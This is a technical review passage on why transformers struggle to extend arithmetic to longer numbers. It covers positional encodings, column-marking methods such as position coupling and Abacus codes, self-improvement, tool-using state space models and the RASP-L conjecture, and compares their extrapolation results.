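*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* tested models on 3*n* + 1 in different number bases, using numbers no longer than those in training. This separates learning the calculation from extending it to longer numbers. The models trained on whole numbers between 1 and 200,000, and the test used 5,000 others from the same range. In bases 6 and 8, every model fitted its training set within 1,500 steps, but reaching 90% accuracy on unseen numbers took about 400 different training numbers in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8. With fewer, accuracy either never reached 90% or rose slowly over tens of thousands of further steps, a delay that researchers call *grokking*. With 64,000 training numbers, models in every base scored at least 99.9%.

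In bases 8 and 16, models trained on slightly too few numbers made more mistakes the further a carry could travel. Longer numbers allow longer carries, so a researcher could easily mistake the effects of this shortage of examples for a failure to extrapolate.

More examples of the same length fixed the shortage of training data, but they may not help with longer problems. In *Faith and Fate*, Nouha Dziri and colleagues spent $50,000 fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. They continued for 60 passes through the data, long after accuracy on the trained sizes had levelled off, but accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

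### Positions that training never reached

The simplest positional encoding is a table of learned vectors, one for each place in the sequence. A sum of two ten-digit numbers, written on one line with its answer, takes up 33 places, and a sum of two 50-digit numbers takes up 153. If the model trains only on the shorter sums, the vectors for places 34 to 153 keep their random starting values. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) describes this problem.

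Other encodings use a formula, for example one based on sine waves, to calculate a value for any position, but the later layers have never received the values for positions beyond the training length. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) starts from this problem, which *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) had already identified as a main obstacle. In one of the 2022 paper's tasks, two encodings did equally well on sequences of the training length, 40, but the sine-wave encoding did much worse at 80. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives the same explanation for models that can add numbers of up to *N* digits but fail at *N* + 1.

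Unseen positions can't be the whole explanation. Shintani's model trained on padded sums that covered every position used in three-digit sums, but it still failed on genuine three-digit sums.

### Digits that no longer line up

A position seen in training can also hold a digit with a different place value when the numbers are longer. The fifth character is the units digit of the second number in 49+07=056, but the hundreds digit of the second number in 049+007=0056. A model that has learned to add the second and fifth characters will now add 4 and 0. Using the distance between digits instead of their positions doesn't help, because the two units digits are three characters apart in the first sum and four in the second.

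Shintani tried six ways of handling position in a one-layer model, including no encoding and simplified versions of schemes built around place value. The model got more than 0.1% of padded sums right only when Shintani added such sums to the training data. Shintani then worked on the remaining faults one at a time. Examples chosen to stop the model from treating the hundreds digit as a sign of a carry raised its scores on three-digit sums only to between 2.5% and 4.5%. The model got the top two digits right much more often but attached the wrong lower digits to them. In a later round, examples that tied the lower digits to the upper ones raised the scores to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for a control trained on the same amount of other data.

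These repairs show that a score of zero on longer sums can result from several separate faults, and that fixing the first may barely change the score. Each repair used data aimed at a specific fault, so the repairs don't show that the model could have extended addition by itself.

### Comparing positional encodings

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared five ways of handling token position on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and SCAN. For each combination of method and task, they trained a transformer with about 107 million weights from scratch three times. On the tasks they generated themselves, they trained on lengths up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. Nearly all the models performed almost perfectly at the trained lengths, so they differed mainly in how well they handled longer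 inputs.

| Treatment of position | How it works | Performance on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Adds a sine-wave vector for each place | Poor |
| Rotary | Rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that the comparison depends on distance | Poor, much like absolute |
| ALiBi | Lowers attention in proportion to distance | Middling |
| T5's relative bias | Learns an adjustment for each distance, with one shared value for all distances above a threshold | Best of the explicit encodings |
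| None | Supplies no position information | As good as T5's or better |

A transformer with no positional encoding can still represent token order, because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If the token at position *t* spreads its attention evenly, the start-of-sequence token gets 1/*t* of that attention, and later layers can recover *t* from this value. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that such a model can represent both absolute positions and relative distances. The attention patterns of their trained models most resembled those of models that use T5's relative position bias.

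The top-ranked encoding may still do badly on a given task. Having the models write out their steps in a scratchpad didn't remove the differences between encodings, since it helped only with addition. The comparison also included three larger models, of about a billion weights, trained on computer code. When these were fine-tuned on the same tasks, the encodings performed identically, because pretraining had already covered far longer sequences than any of the test problems. This fits the idea that the choice of encoding matters most when a test goes beyond the trained positions.

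*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, September 2026) found that how far back a model has to look also matters when sequence length is fixed. The study kept every sequence at 256 tokens and changed only this distance. The model read ten numbers and a marker, then random filler, then a second marker, and then had to reproduce the ten numbers. The delay was between 15 and 25 tokens in training and up to 120 in the test. A harder version asked for only the even numbers.

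Models with rotary encoding, ALiBi and no positional encoding all did well at the trained delays. At other delays, the models with no encoding did best and the rotary models did worst. Extra length and unfamiliar positions can't explain the errors, because the sequences were no longer than those in training. Nevermann and Gros suggest that the models had trouble telling how far back the first marker was. Addition creates the same difficulty, because matching digits are further apart in longer numbers.

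Widening the range of training delays from 0–5 to 0–50 improved performance on new delays, but by less than the range had grown. Small models without the encoding struggled to learn the copying task even at trained delays, and Shintani's tiny model without one got only 9% of ordinary two-digit sums right. Nevermann and Gros took their main results from the best of five training runs. Their models also received the correct earlier tokens at every step, so mistakes could not build up as they can when a model adds numbers using its own earlier output.

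### More tokens, larger tokens and more steps

Attention also changes with length because its weights must add up to 1. The model gives every available token a score, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the relevant digit scores 5 points higher than every other token. It receives 82% of the attention among 33 tokens but only 49% among 153, and the other tokens share the rest. A larger gap in scores would prevent this, but training on short sums puts little pressure on the model to learn one.

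Wei blames this effect for transformers' failure to repeat their updates on larger multiplication grids. Adding sinusoidal or rotary position encodings made no difference. Wei's explanation is plausible, but the experiments compared whole designs and did not change the attention formula alone.

Tokenisation can add to the misalignment. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1482 into 148 and 2, and 14823 into 148 and 23. The token 148 stands for 148 tens in the first number and 148 hundreds in the second. Grouping also increases the number of cases in each step of column addition, from 200 with single digits to two million with three-digit groups (a million pairs of groups, each with or without a carry). Shintani's models used one token per digit and still failed, so splitting numbers into digits isn't sufficient.

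A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but adding longer numbers takes more steps. Qiu and colleagues found that each attention head in their one-layer model of five-digit addition covered only three adjacent columns. Because carries rarely pass through many columns in random sums, a model that applied this three-column method perfectly would still get about 81% of random 50-digit sums right.

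Limited look-ahead can therefore explain errors on long carries, but not the sudden collapse that Barman and colleagues found just beyond the training range. Extra layers would extend the look-ahead, and researchers can use formal theory to determine how many layers a given task requires.

Writing out the steps gets round the fixed number of layers but allows mistakes to accumulate. Dziri and colleagues derived a bound on this. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *ε*, and a wrong intermediate result returns to the right one with probability at most *c*. If *sₙ* is the chance of being right after *n* steps, then

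*sₙ* ≤ (1 − *ε*)*sₙ₋₁* + *c*(1 − *sₙ₋₁*)

With *ε* at 1% and *c* at 0.1%, the chance of being right is at most about 61% after 50 steps, and this bound falls towards 9% as more steps are added. The same reasoning applies to a person who makes occasional mistakes. It assumes that each step is as reliable in a long problem as in a short one, so it predicts a gradual decline in accuracy and doesn't explain sudden collapses.

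These obstacles can be overcome. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on addition with reversed answers failed beyond the training length, but models also trained on longer examples of related tasks succeeded. The models' design could therefore support longer sums, but training on short sums alone had not produced a method that worked for them.

### Matching familiar calculations

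Training on short numbers favours any method that gives the right answers on them, even if it fails on longer ones. Multiplication has shortcuts for parts of the answer, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit is strongly related to their first digits. Dziri and colleagues predicted that models would learn these shortcuts and found that they did, which explains why wrong answers often begin and end with the correct digits.

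They also proposed a broader explanation, in which a model matches pieces of a problem to calculations it has already seen. To test it, they represented each multiplication as a graph of steps and counted how often each step in a test problem, together with everything leading up to it, had occurred in the training data. These combinations had occurred much more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong.

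The models' written work fits this account. Most steps near the start were correct, but the share of correct steps fell towards zero as the calculation got deeper. Mistakes inherited from earlier steps usually outnumbered new ones, so the models could often do a single step but not a whole chain. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written work with at least one error, so in those cases the written steps can't have produced the answer.

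The matching result is only a correlation, though, as Dziri and colleagues acknowledge. They analysed scratchpads and had no access to the models' internal activity. Problems made of common pieces may simply be easier. A general procedure would also reuse familiar single steps, so only the matching of longer pieces supports the account.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. Their main technique was to run the model on one problem, replace one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measure how the answer changed. A few attention heads brought the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where later layers built up the answer.

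About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most correct answers. Many responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain interval. No single neuron identified 158 as the answer, but several raised its score, and their combined effect made it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*. They were able to match 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern of this kind.

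They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the neurons contribute to the answers.

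The finding is limited evidence about long numbers. Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it had no separate digits to work on, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model with one token per digit might behave differently. They also defined the patterns themselves, and people may see neat categories where the model has none. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 would plainly be no use for a 50-digit result, but this is an inference, because the study did not test how the model handles longer numbers.

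Small transformers that read numbers one digit at a time can learn something more like a procedure, such as the carry classification that Quirke and colleagues found. The bag of heuristics may therefore result more from multi-digit tokens and general training text than from the transformer architecture.

### A multiplication model taken apart

Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order, and it failed to learn the task. It got about 81% of individual digits right but under 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer model did no better. Both models learned the outer digits of the answer but never mastered the middle ones, which combine the most digit products.

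Either of two changes to training fixed this without changing the model's design. In the first, the model initially trained on written intermediate steps, and the researchers removed eight tokens of them at each pass through the data until only the problem and answer remained. This model scored 100%. In the second, the model never saw written steps, but an added training signal trained two of its attention heads to predict the running total for each column, and the model scored 99%.

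Bai and colleagues then traced how the first of these models stores and retrieves its partial products. If the digits of the two numbers are *a₀* to *a₃* and *b₀* to *b₃*, counting from the units, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on three products, *a₂b₀*, *a₁b₁* and *a₀b₂*, plus the carry from the tens.

1. As the model reads the problem, attention heads in the first layer each pick out one digit from each number. At the token for *b₂*, for example, one head attends to *a₁* and *b₁* and another to *a₀* and *b₂*.
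2. The model stores information about each product at the token where the heads picked out its digits.
3. When it has to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer attend to the tokens that hold the three products, and to tokens that hold what it needs for the carry.

The researchers could also read the running total for each column much more accurately from this model's internal activity than from the failed model's. When they changed an input digit, the failed model's middle answer digits often did not change as they should.

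The popular UChicago News article *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results. The experiment points to training instead, because the same architecture stored and retrieved these results once it had a better training signal. The article also says that even state-of-the-art systems fail, but Bai and colleagues mention that some recent proprietary models solve such problems, possibly with tools.

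Bai and colleagues used only problems with two four-digit numbers, and the storage scheme may well depend on that length. Multiplying two five-digit numbers involves 25 products of digit pairs instead of 16, and the tokens that held particular products would no longer be in the same places.

### What a reusable step would look like

To show that a model contains a step it can use at any length, a researcher would have to find more than a correct answer or a tidy attention pattern. For column addition, good evidence would include the following:

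- The same components do the work in every column, so that disabling them harms the third column and the thirtieth alike.
- A carry has the same internal form everywhere. Copying it from one column into another should change the next digit just as a real carry would.
- The model finds the next column by a cue that remains valid in longer numbers, rather than by a trained place or distance.
- Small inaccuracies in the carry disappear at each step instead of growing.

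Being able to read a quantity from a model's activity doesn't show that the model learned to compute it. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, a simple classifier perfectly recovered the input's remainder after division by 16 from both a trained network and an untrained one with random weights, because the input's last two digits already determine the remainder. Training made a difference for the first digit of the answer, which the classifier recovered 99.5% of the time from the trained network and 85% from the untrained one.

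Some networks have such a step by design. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* that a general method needs local updates, the same rule at every place and time, and states that resist noise. A network built on these principles and trained on 16-digit addition added million-digit numbers without error. Like Wei's multiplication network, it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells updated repeatedly by the same rule. The network learns only this rule, because the repetition is built into its design. The result shows that these conditions are sufficient for addition, but Wei's argument that they are also necessary rests largely on analogies with physics.

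Even a reusable rule may extend to longer inputs but not to more deeply nested ones. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), Wei trained a similar network to judge whether arithmetic expressions of up to 12 tokens were well formed. The network remained perfect on flat expressions of 1,000 tokens but failed on brackets nested two or more deep, which were rare in its training data. Adding expressions with two to four levels of nesting to that data let it handle ten levels but made it somewhat worse on long flat expressions.

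The evidence that transformers use a repeated step is partial. The attention heads that Qiu and colleagues examined moved across the columns in order, as a repeated step would require, and the models of Quirke and colleagues classified carries in a way that would work at any length. Neither group, nor Bai and colleagues, examined the mechanism they found on numbers longer than those in training. A direct test would be to take a transformer that adds longer numbers correctly and copy a carry from a column within the training range to one beyond it.

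## Which changes let a model extend arithmetic to longer numbers, and what does their success show?

The methods that extend arithmetic furthest either mark which digits belong in the same column or break the calculation into steps that look alike at every length. With this help, networks trained on numbers of 5 to 30 digits have added numbers of 200 to 1,000 digits. Other methods put long examples into the training data, so their success isn't always length extrapolation. Researchers also base much of the help on how people do sums on paper, so it's hard to tell how much of the method a network has learned for itself.

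### Marking the columns

Writing the answer backwards means a model doesn't have to look ahead for carries, but the models in *Extrapolation by Association* that were trained only on reversed sums failed on longer ones. They still had to find the two digits that belong in the next column, which are further apart in longer sums.

*Index hints* mark each digit's column with a letter. After padding with zeros, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2, so a "d" comes before every units digit and a "c" before every tens digit. The hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write them in its answer too. Training with hints also gives unreliable results. When Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained models this way from different random starting points in 2024, some were nearly perfect on 100-digit sums, while others got no 90-digit sums right.

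Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, moved this information into the positional encoding. Digits with the same place value receive the same position code. For 653 + 49, with padding and a reversed answer, the codes could be:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position code | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

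In the sum 653 + 049 = 702, the units digits 3, 9 and 2 share code 8, the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 share code 7, and the hundreds digits 6, 0 and 7 share code 6. The starting number changes at random during training, so short sums train the position codes that longer sums will need.

Suppose the model has written 2 and 0 and must now write the hundreds digit. The two hundreds digits, 6 and 0, add up to 6. The model can determine whether to add a carry from the tens column, including the answer digit already written there. Since 5 + 4 = 9 but the written digit is 0, a carry must have come in from the units and made the total 10. That sends a carry to the hundreds, so the hundreds digit is 7. The model never has to use digits from more than one column back, however many columns a carry has passed through.

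Cho and colleagues found attention patterns that fit this method in a one-layer model. One attention head looked at the two digits to be added, and the other looked at the three digits that reveal the carry. The model was trained on sums of up to five digits and examined on six-digit sums, so the pattern continued at least one column past the training range. They observed the attention but did not alter it, so this is indirect evidence that the model uses the carry in this way.

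One-layer models trained on up to 30 digits got over 95% of 200-digit sums right, the longest their codes allowed. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70, and training on up to 20 was enough for 135. The proportional gain shrinks at greater lengths, since training on up to 160 digits extended the range only to 500. When Cho and colleagues gave models index hints instead, the models reached at most 50 digits and failed completely at 70. The hints contain nearly the same information as the codes, so how a model receives that information matters a great deal.

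They also proved that one layer with two attention heads is enough to add numbers of up to 2^⌊(*d* − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where *d* is the length of the model's internal vectors. With *d* = 64, the limit is about 8.4 million digits. The proof uses weights set by hand, which training may not produce.

At about the same time, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) introduced a similar method, Abacus embeddings, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. It counts digits from the start of each number. If every number is reversed, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 356 + 94 = 207, and the codes are 1, 2, 3 for the first number, 1, 2 for the second and 1, 2, 3 for the answer. The units digits all get code 1 without padding. The starting value of the count again varies in training. Assigning the codes only requires recognising runs of digits, whereas position coupling needs a separate rule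 for each kind of problem. Ordinary transformers trained with Abacus codes on sums of up to 20 digits averaged 92.9% accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits.

### Changing the training data

An earlier, simpler change of encoding extended addition to longer numbers, but not multiplication. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, a model with relative positional encodings was trained on sums of up to five digits and got 98% of 15-digit sums right, though only 18% at 20 digits. With the same encodings, models learned to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit ones, but scored zero once the longer number had six digits.

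The researchers then tried *priming*, mixing a few long examples into the training set. When 50 of the 5,000 numbers in the set were 35 digits long, the model learned to multiply both 5-digit and 35-digit numbers almost perfectly. With fewer than 25 long numbers, it did not learn the longer problems. When the researchers instead taught the longer problems in a second stage of training, they needed about 1,000 long numbers, and the model could no longer do the short problems.

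Although there were only 50 long numbers, each appeared about 1,500 times with freshly chosen multipliers, so the model trained on about 75,000 long problems. Priming with 35-digit numbers didn't help at any other length, and a model primed with only even lengths failed at odd ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that a mind with almost exactly this pattern would be a problem for their theory. To cover every length from 6 to 35 digits, the researchers had to include examples of every length, 500 numbers in all.

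Training on longer examples of related tasks can also help a model add longer numbers. *Extrapolation by Association* trained models on reversed addition of up to 16 digits, together with two simpler tasks of up to 32 digits. One task adds each column and drops the carry, and the other marks the columns that produce a carry. For 47 + 38, the first gives 75 and the second marks the units column. Adding that carry to the tens digit gives 85. The best models could add numbers of up to 32 digits, but accuracy was low beyond that.

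Longer inputs alone don't explain the gain. Addition did not improve when the extra task was to copy the first of the two numbers, in the same format and at the same lengths. It did improve when the extra task was subtraction. Models that extended addition tended to use the same attention heads for both tasks. The benefit was weaker when the extra tasks were more than about twice as long as the sums. It also varied widely between five runs that differed only in their random starting weights, and within a run it came and went as training continued.

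In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had models produce their own long training examples. They first trained a model on reversed sums of up to 16 digits with correct answers. The model then answered 50,000 sums of 17 digits, and they continued training it on those answers as if they were all correct. Each further round added one digit. Eventually the model, an ordinary transformer with no positional encoding, added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

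Mistakes can build up in this process, because a model that trains on wrong answers makes more of them in the next round. With answers in the ordinary order, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. Wrong answers were often too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, models that started from 10-digit sums reached 70 digits with over 98% accuracy.

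Multiplication needed a second filter. Five models with different random starts answered the same problems, and the researchers kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. For five-digit by six-digit problems, this raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 93.3%. With both filters, models that started from five-digit numbers learned to multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly. Neither filter uses the true answers, but someone still has to decide how to lengthen the problems at each step. The models did badly when Lee and colleagues moved straight from five-digit pairs to six-digit pairs, so the researchers lengthened one number at a time.

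### Scratchpads, loops and tools

A scratchpad helps a model most with longer inputs when each new symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. For 0101, the model writes 0110, where each digit is the answer for the string so far (1 for odd, 0 for even). To write the next digit, it needs only the digit it just wrote and the next digit of the input.

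In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), Cho, Cha and colleagues tested this format, which Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2022. Accuracy fell to chance just beyond the training lengths without the scratchpad, but models that used it did well on strings of up to 35 digits. Adding position coupling made them nearly perfect at 100 digits.

The same combination worked for sums of many numbers. To add 57, 48 and 96, the model writes the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201. Each digit has two position codes, one for its place value and one for which number in the list it belongs to. The models trained on sums of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, and the best design got at least 90% of problems right at every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest problems require 1,023 correct symbols in a row, so a model that gets 90%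 of them right makes about one mistake in 10,000 symbols. The scratchpad with other encodings failed at 13 numbers of 13 digits, and coupling without the scratchpad failed as soon as problems exceeded the training range.

To multiply 37 by 925, the model first writes 185, 74 and 333, the products of 37 with 5, 2 and 9. It then adds them, shifting each one place further left than the one before, to get 34,225. Models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with about 79% accuracy. Earlier work had usually lengthened only one of the two numbers.

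Looped transformers also provide more steps of calculation. McLeish and colleagues combined looping with Abacus codes and with extra connections that feed the original problem into the later layers. Accuracy on sums beyond the training range rose from 92.9% to 99.1%. In other tests, looping has helped less or lowered accuracy. The best looped model in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* scored 98.3% on 15-digit sums, compared with 97.2% for the best ordinary one. When McLeish and colleagues tested models on sorting longer lists of longer numbers, looping lowered the share of lists sorted correctly from 4.5% to 2.6%.

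The largest gains in addition among these studies came from networks that used an external tool. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studied *state space models*, which read one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. Without a tool, such a network must fail on long enough sums, because once it has read the problem, its answer can depend only on its memory. A memory of 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible states, but two 400-digit numbers have more than 10^400 possible sums, so the network can't produce most of them. Writing out more reasoning doesn't help, because the reasoning depends on the same memory.

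The tool gives the network two pointers that it can move along the text to reread digits:

1. It moves the pointers to the units digits of the two numbers.
2. It reads both digits, writes their sum and the new carry, and moves both pointers one place to the left.
3. When the digits run out, it moves a pointer back through what it has written and copies out the answer in the normal order.

After training on worked examples of this procedure for numbers of up to five digits, Mamba, a state space model, got every 1,000-digit sum in the test right. It also learned to multiply 1,000-digit numbers by one- or two-digit numbers after training on up to 10 digits. Training on up to 20 digits made the multiplication results stable across repeated runs.

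The choice of tool mattered. When the network could only send both numbers to a calculator in a single command, it succeeded on five-digit sums but hardly extended to longer ones. The calculator can add numbers of any length, but the network still had to copy them into the command from its fixed memory.

Transformers trained on the same worked examples also failed to extend addition to longer numbers. Malach and colleagues did not isolate the cause. It may be that a transformer attends to a growing record of commands and readings, while a state space model's memory can return to the same few states in every column.

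Malach and colleagues also proved that a network with this kind of tool can extend any computable task to longer inputs, given suitable training examples, which must include nearly all the combinations of internal state and symbol that the procedure uses. The learner in the proof looks up what to do in each case. Someone with a table of the 60 pairs of remainder and digit could divide a number of any length by 6 in much the same way.

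### Is long-range dependency part of multiplication?

The pointers give the network distant digits side by side, so it never has to combine information across the whole problem in one step. Wei argued in 2026 that multiplication can always be treated this way, and that its supposed long-range dependency is a "mirage" produced by writing numbers on one line and processing them with a transformer. As evidence, Wei presented a grid of digit products in which every update involves only neighbouring cells.

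Wei recognised that a local layout always exists, because a Turing machine can carry out any computation by moving one cell at a time. Wei therefore added a second condition, that a dependency is a mirage only if the local version also has a simpler rule and extends to longer inputs. Multiplication seems to meet both conditions, at least in binary.

The argument shows that no single step has to reach far. The leading digits of a product still depend on digits at the other end, whose influence has to cross the grid, and this took 4,106 rounds for the 4,096-bit numbers. The layout determines whether a network has to handle that dependency in one step or in many small ones. On the grid, the total work grows with the cube of the length, compared with the square for a transformer.

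### How far the methods extend

The table compares the main results, using the extrapolation factor where the training data allow a clear one. "History" marks results from before 2025.

| Method and task | Source | Longest in training | Longest handled | Accuracy | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions, addition | *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, 2023 (history) | 5 digits | 15 digits | 98% | 3 |
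| Priming, multiplication by three digits | *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, 2023 (history) | 35 digits | 35 digits | near 100% | 1 |
| Index hints, addition | Cho and colleagues, 2024 (history) | 30 digits | at most 50 digits | over 95% | at most 1.7 |
| Position coupling, addition | Cho and colleagues, 2024 (history) | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% | 6.7 |
| Abacus codes with looping, addition | McLeish and colleagues, 2024 (history) | 20 digits | 100 digits | 99% on average | 5 |
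| Scratchpad and coupling, many-number addition | Cho and colleagues, 2024 (history) | 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits | at least 90% | 3 in each direction |
| Scratchpad and coupling, multiplication | Cho and colleagues, 2024 (history) | 10 × 10 digits | 20 × 15 digits | 79% | 2 and 1.5 |
| Longer related tasks, addition | *Extrapolation by Association*, 2025 | 16 digits (related tasks 32) | 32 digits | varies by run | 2, or 1 counting related tasks |
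| Self-improvement, addition | Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 16 digits with correct answers | 100 digits | near 100% | 6.3 from correct answers |
| Self-improvement, multiplication | Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 5 × 5 digits with correct answers | 9 × 9 digits | near 100% | 1.8 from correct answers |
| Pointer tool, addition | Malach and colleagues, 2025 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 100% | 200 |
| Pointer tool, multiplication by one or two digits | Malach and colleagues, 2025 | 10 digits | 1,000 digits | 100% | 100 |
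| Cellular automaton, binary multiplication | Wei, 2026 | 6 bits | 4,096 bits | 100% | 683 |

The factors are only roughly comparable. Lee and colleagues stopped after a chosen number of rounds, and several other tests stopped at the longest length the researchers had planned. The scores also come from different selections of runs. Cho and colleagues reported the median run, McLeish and colleagues the average of three, and Malach and colleagues the better of two.

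Priming doesn't count as length extrapolation, because the model trained on problems of the test length and did not improve at other lengths. Its success shows efficient learning, since a few long numbers were enough when the model was also learning from many short ones.

Training on longer related tasks is a mixed case. The models had never added 32-digit numbers, but they had trained on other operations at that length. Only the combination of operation and length was new, so the experiment resembles a recombination split. With the two carry tasks, the models had even practised both parts of a 32-digit sum separately. Their failure beyond 32 digits supports this reading.

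Self-improvement counts as extrapolation if it is measured against the correct answers that people supplied, which stopped at 16 digits. But each model went only slightly beyond the lengths in its latest training set, so the process extends addition a long way through many short extrapolations, with new training at every stage.

Random starting positions train the position codes that longer numbers will use without showing the model any long sums, so results with Abacus codes and position coupling count as evidence that a model can extend arithmetic to longer numbers. They show that a model can repeat the column step once the codes for further columns have been trained, but not what would happen in a column without a trained code.

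### Did the designers supply the method?

With position coupling, a program lines up the digits before the model sees the problem. One can therefore object that the model learned only the easier part, adding each column and passing on the carry, and did not discover place value. Cho and colleagues say they aim to give a transformer the "known" structure of a task, and they leave discovering unknown structure to future work.

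The objection is stronger for the methods with the largest factors. Malach and colleagues' examples spell out every pointer movement and carry, and the network passes only if it reproduces the whole procedure exactly. Wei used the true rule to generate the correct next state of the grid for every training example. Each cell also received an input marking its value as odd or even, which is exactly the information needed to work out a binary carry. These networks did not have to find the procedure, although learning to follow a given one reliably for thousands of steps is an achievement.

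Every learner needs some bias, because short sums are compatible with both addition and endless quus-like alternatives, so something other than the examples must favour addition. But some biases are more specific than others. A preference for using the same step in every column would help with many tasks, far more than a code that marks which three digits belong together in a sum.

Defenders can also point out that people don't discover column addition either. Teachers show children how to write units under units, and McLeish and colleagues modelled their codes on this. The comparison is fair for the layout, but a child who has learned it can line up two numbers from a shopping list without help, while position coupling needs a program to label each new problem. A model that uses position coupling is more like a child who always works on paper with the columns already labelled. Abacus codes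 need less outside help, since one rule labels every number in a text.

Some of the benefit of Abacus codes carries over to other tasks. With the same settings, McLeish and colleagues trained models on a mixture of addition and subtraction, and both extended to much longer numbers. The benefit was more limited in sorting, where models trained on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus codes, which mark each digit's position within its number, raised accuracy from 55% to 69% compared with FIRE, a strong general-purpose encoding. When the lists grew to 30 numbers instead, the codes lowered accuracy from 21% to 10%. In multiplication, models using the codes were nearly perfect within the training range of 15 digits but failed to extend to problems where both numbers were longer.

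Self-improvement depends less on the structure of arithmetic. Lee and colleagues used a similar procedure for copying text and finding paths through mazes, with no special position codes. The bias can also come from pretraining on ordinary text. *Extrapolation by Association* took a small language model, SmolLM-360M, at successive stages of its pretraining and trained each version on short reversed sums. The later versions extended addition further, although the model could hardly do such sums before this training. Nobody designed the pretraining around columns, though the text may have included long numbers or other patterns that helped.

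The objection is therefore right about what many of these models discovered. But labelling the columns did help transformers at 200 digits, which shows that they can learn a column step from short sums and repeat it. Finding the right digits must therefore have been a large part of the earlier difficulty. The weak results with index hints show that supplying the structure doesn't guarantee success.

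## Can one predict which tasks a transformer will extend to longer inputs?

For many simple tasks, one can predict whether a transformer will extend them to longer inputs. It usually will if a short program, made only of operations that transformers perform easily, solves the task at every length, and it usually won't otherwise. Researchers have proved a version of this for an idealised form of training and, for one class of tasks, turned it into a test that a computer can run. It is harder to predict how long the training examples must be, or whether ordinary training will find a solution when one exists.

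### The RASP-L conjecture

Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* They conjectured that a transformer is likely to extend a task under three conditions:

- One transformer, with the same weights throughout, can solve the task at every length.
- A short program in a language called RASP-L can express that solution.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fit them and then fail on longer inputs.

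RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language for transformers that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can change every token separately, or let each token collect information from earlier tokens that meet some condition, as attention does. Programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They can check which of two positions comes first and move one place forwards or backwards, but they can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Zhou and colleagues excluded such arithmetic because a positional encoding that supports it at length 20 may not support it at length 50.

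Counting fits the conjecture. Given 2 and 5, the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A program can find the two given numbers, write the first, and then keep adding 1 to the last number written until it reaches the second. Each new number takes the same few look-ups, however long the count. Models trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on counts of 100. Training only on counts of the same length breaks the third condition, and models trained that way did not extend to longer counts at all.

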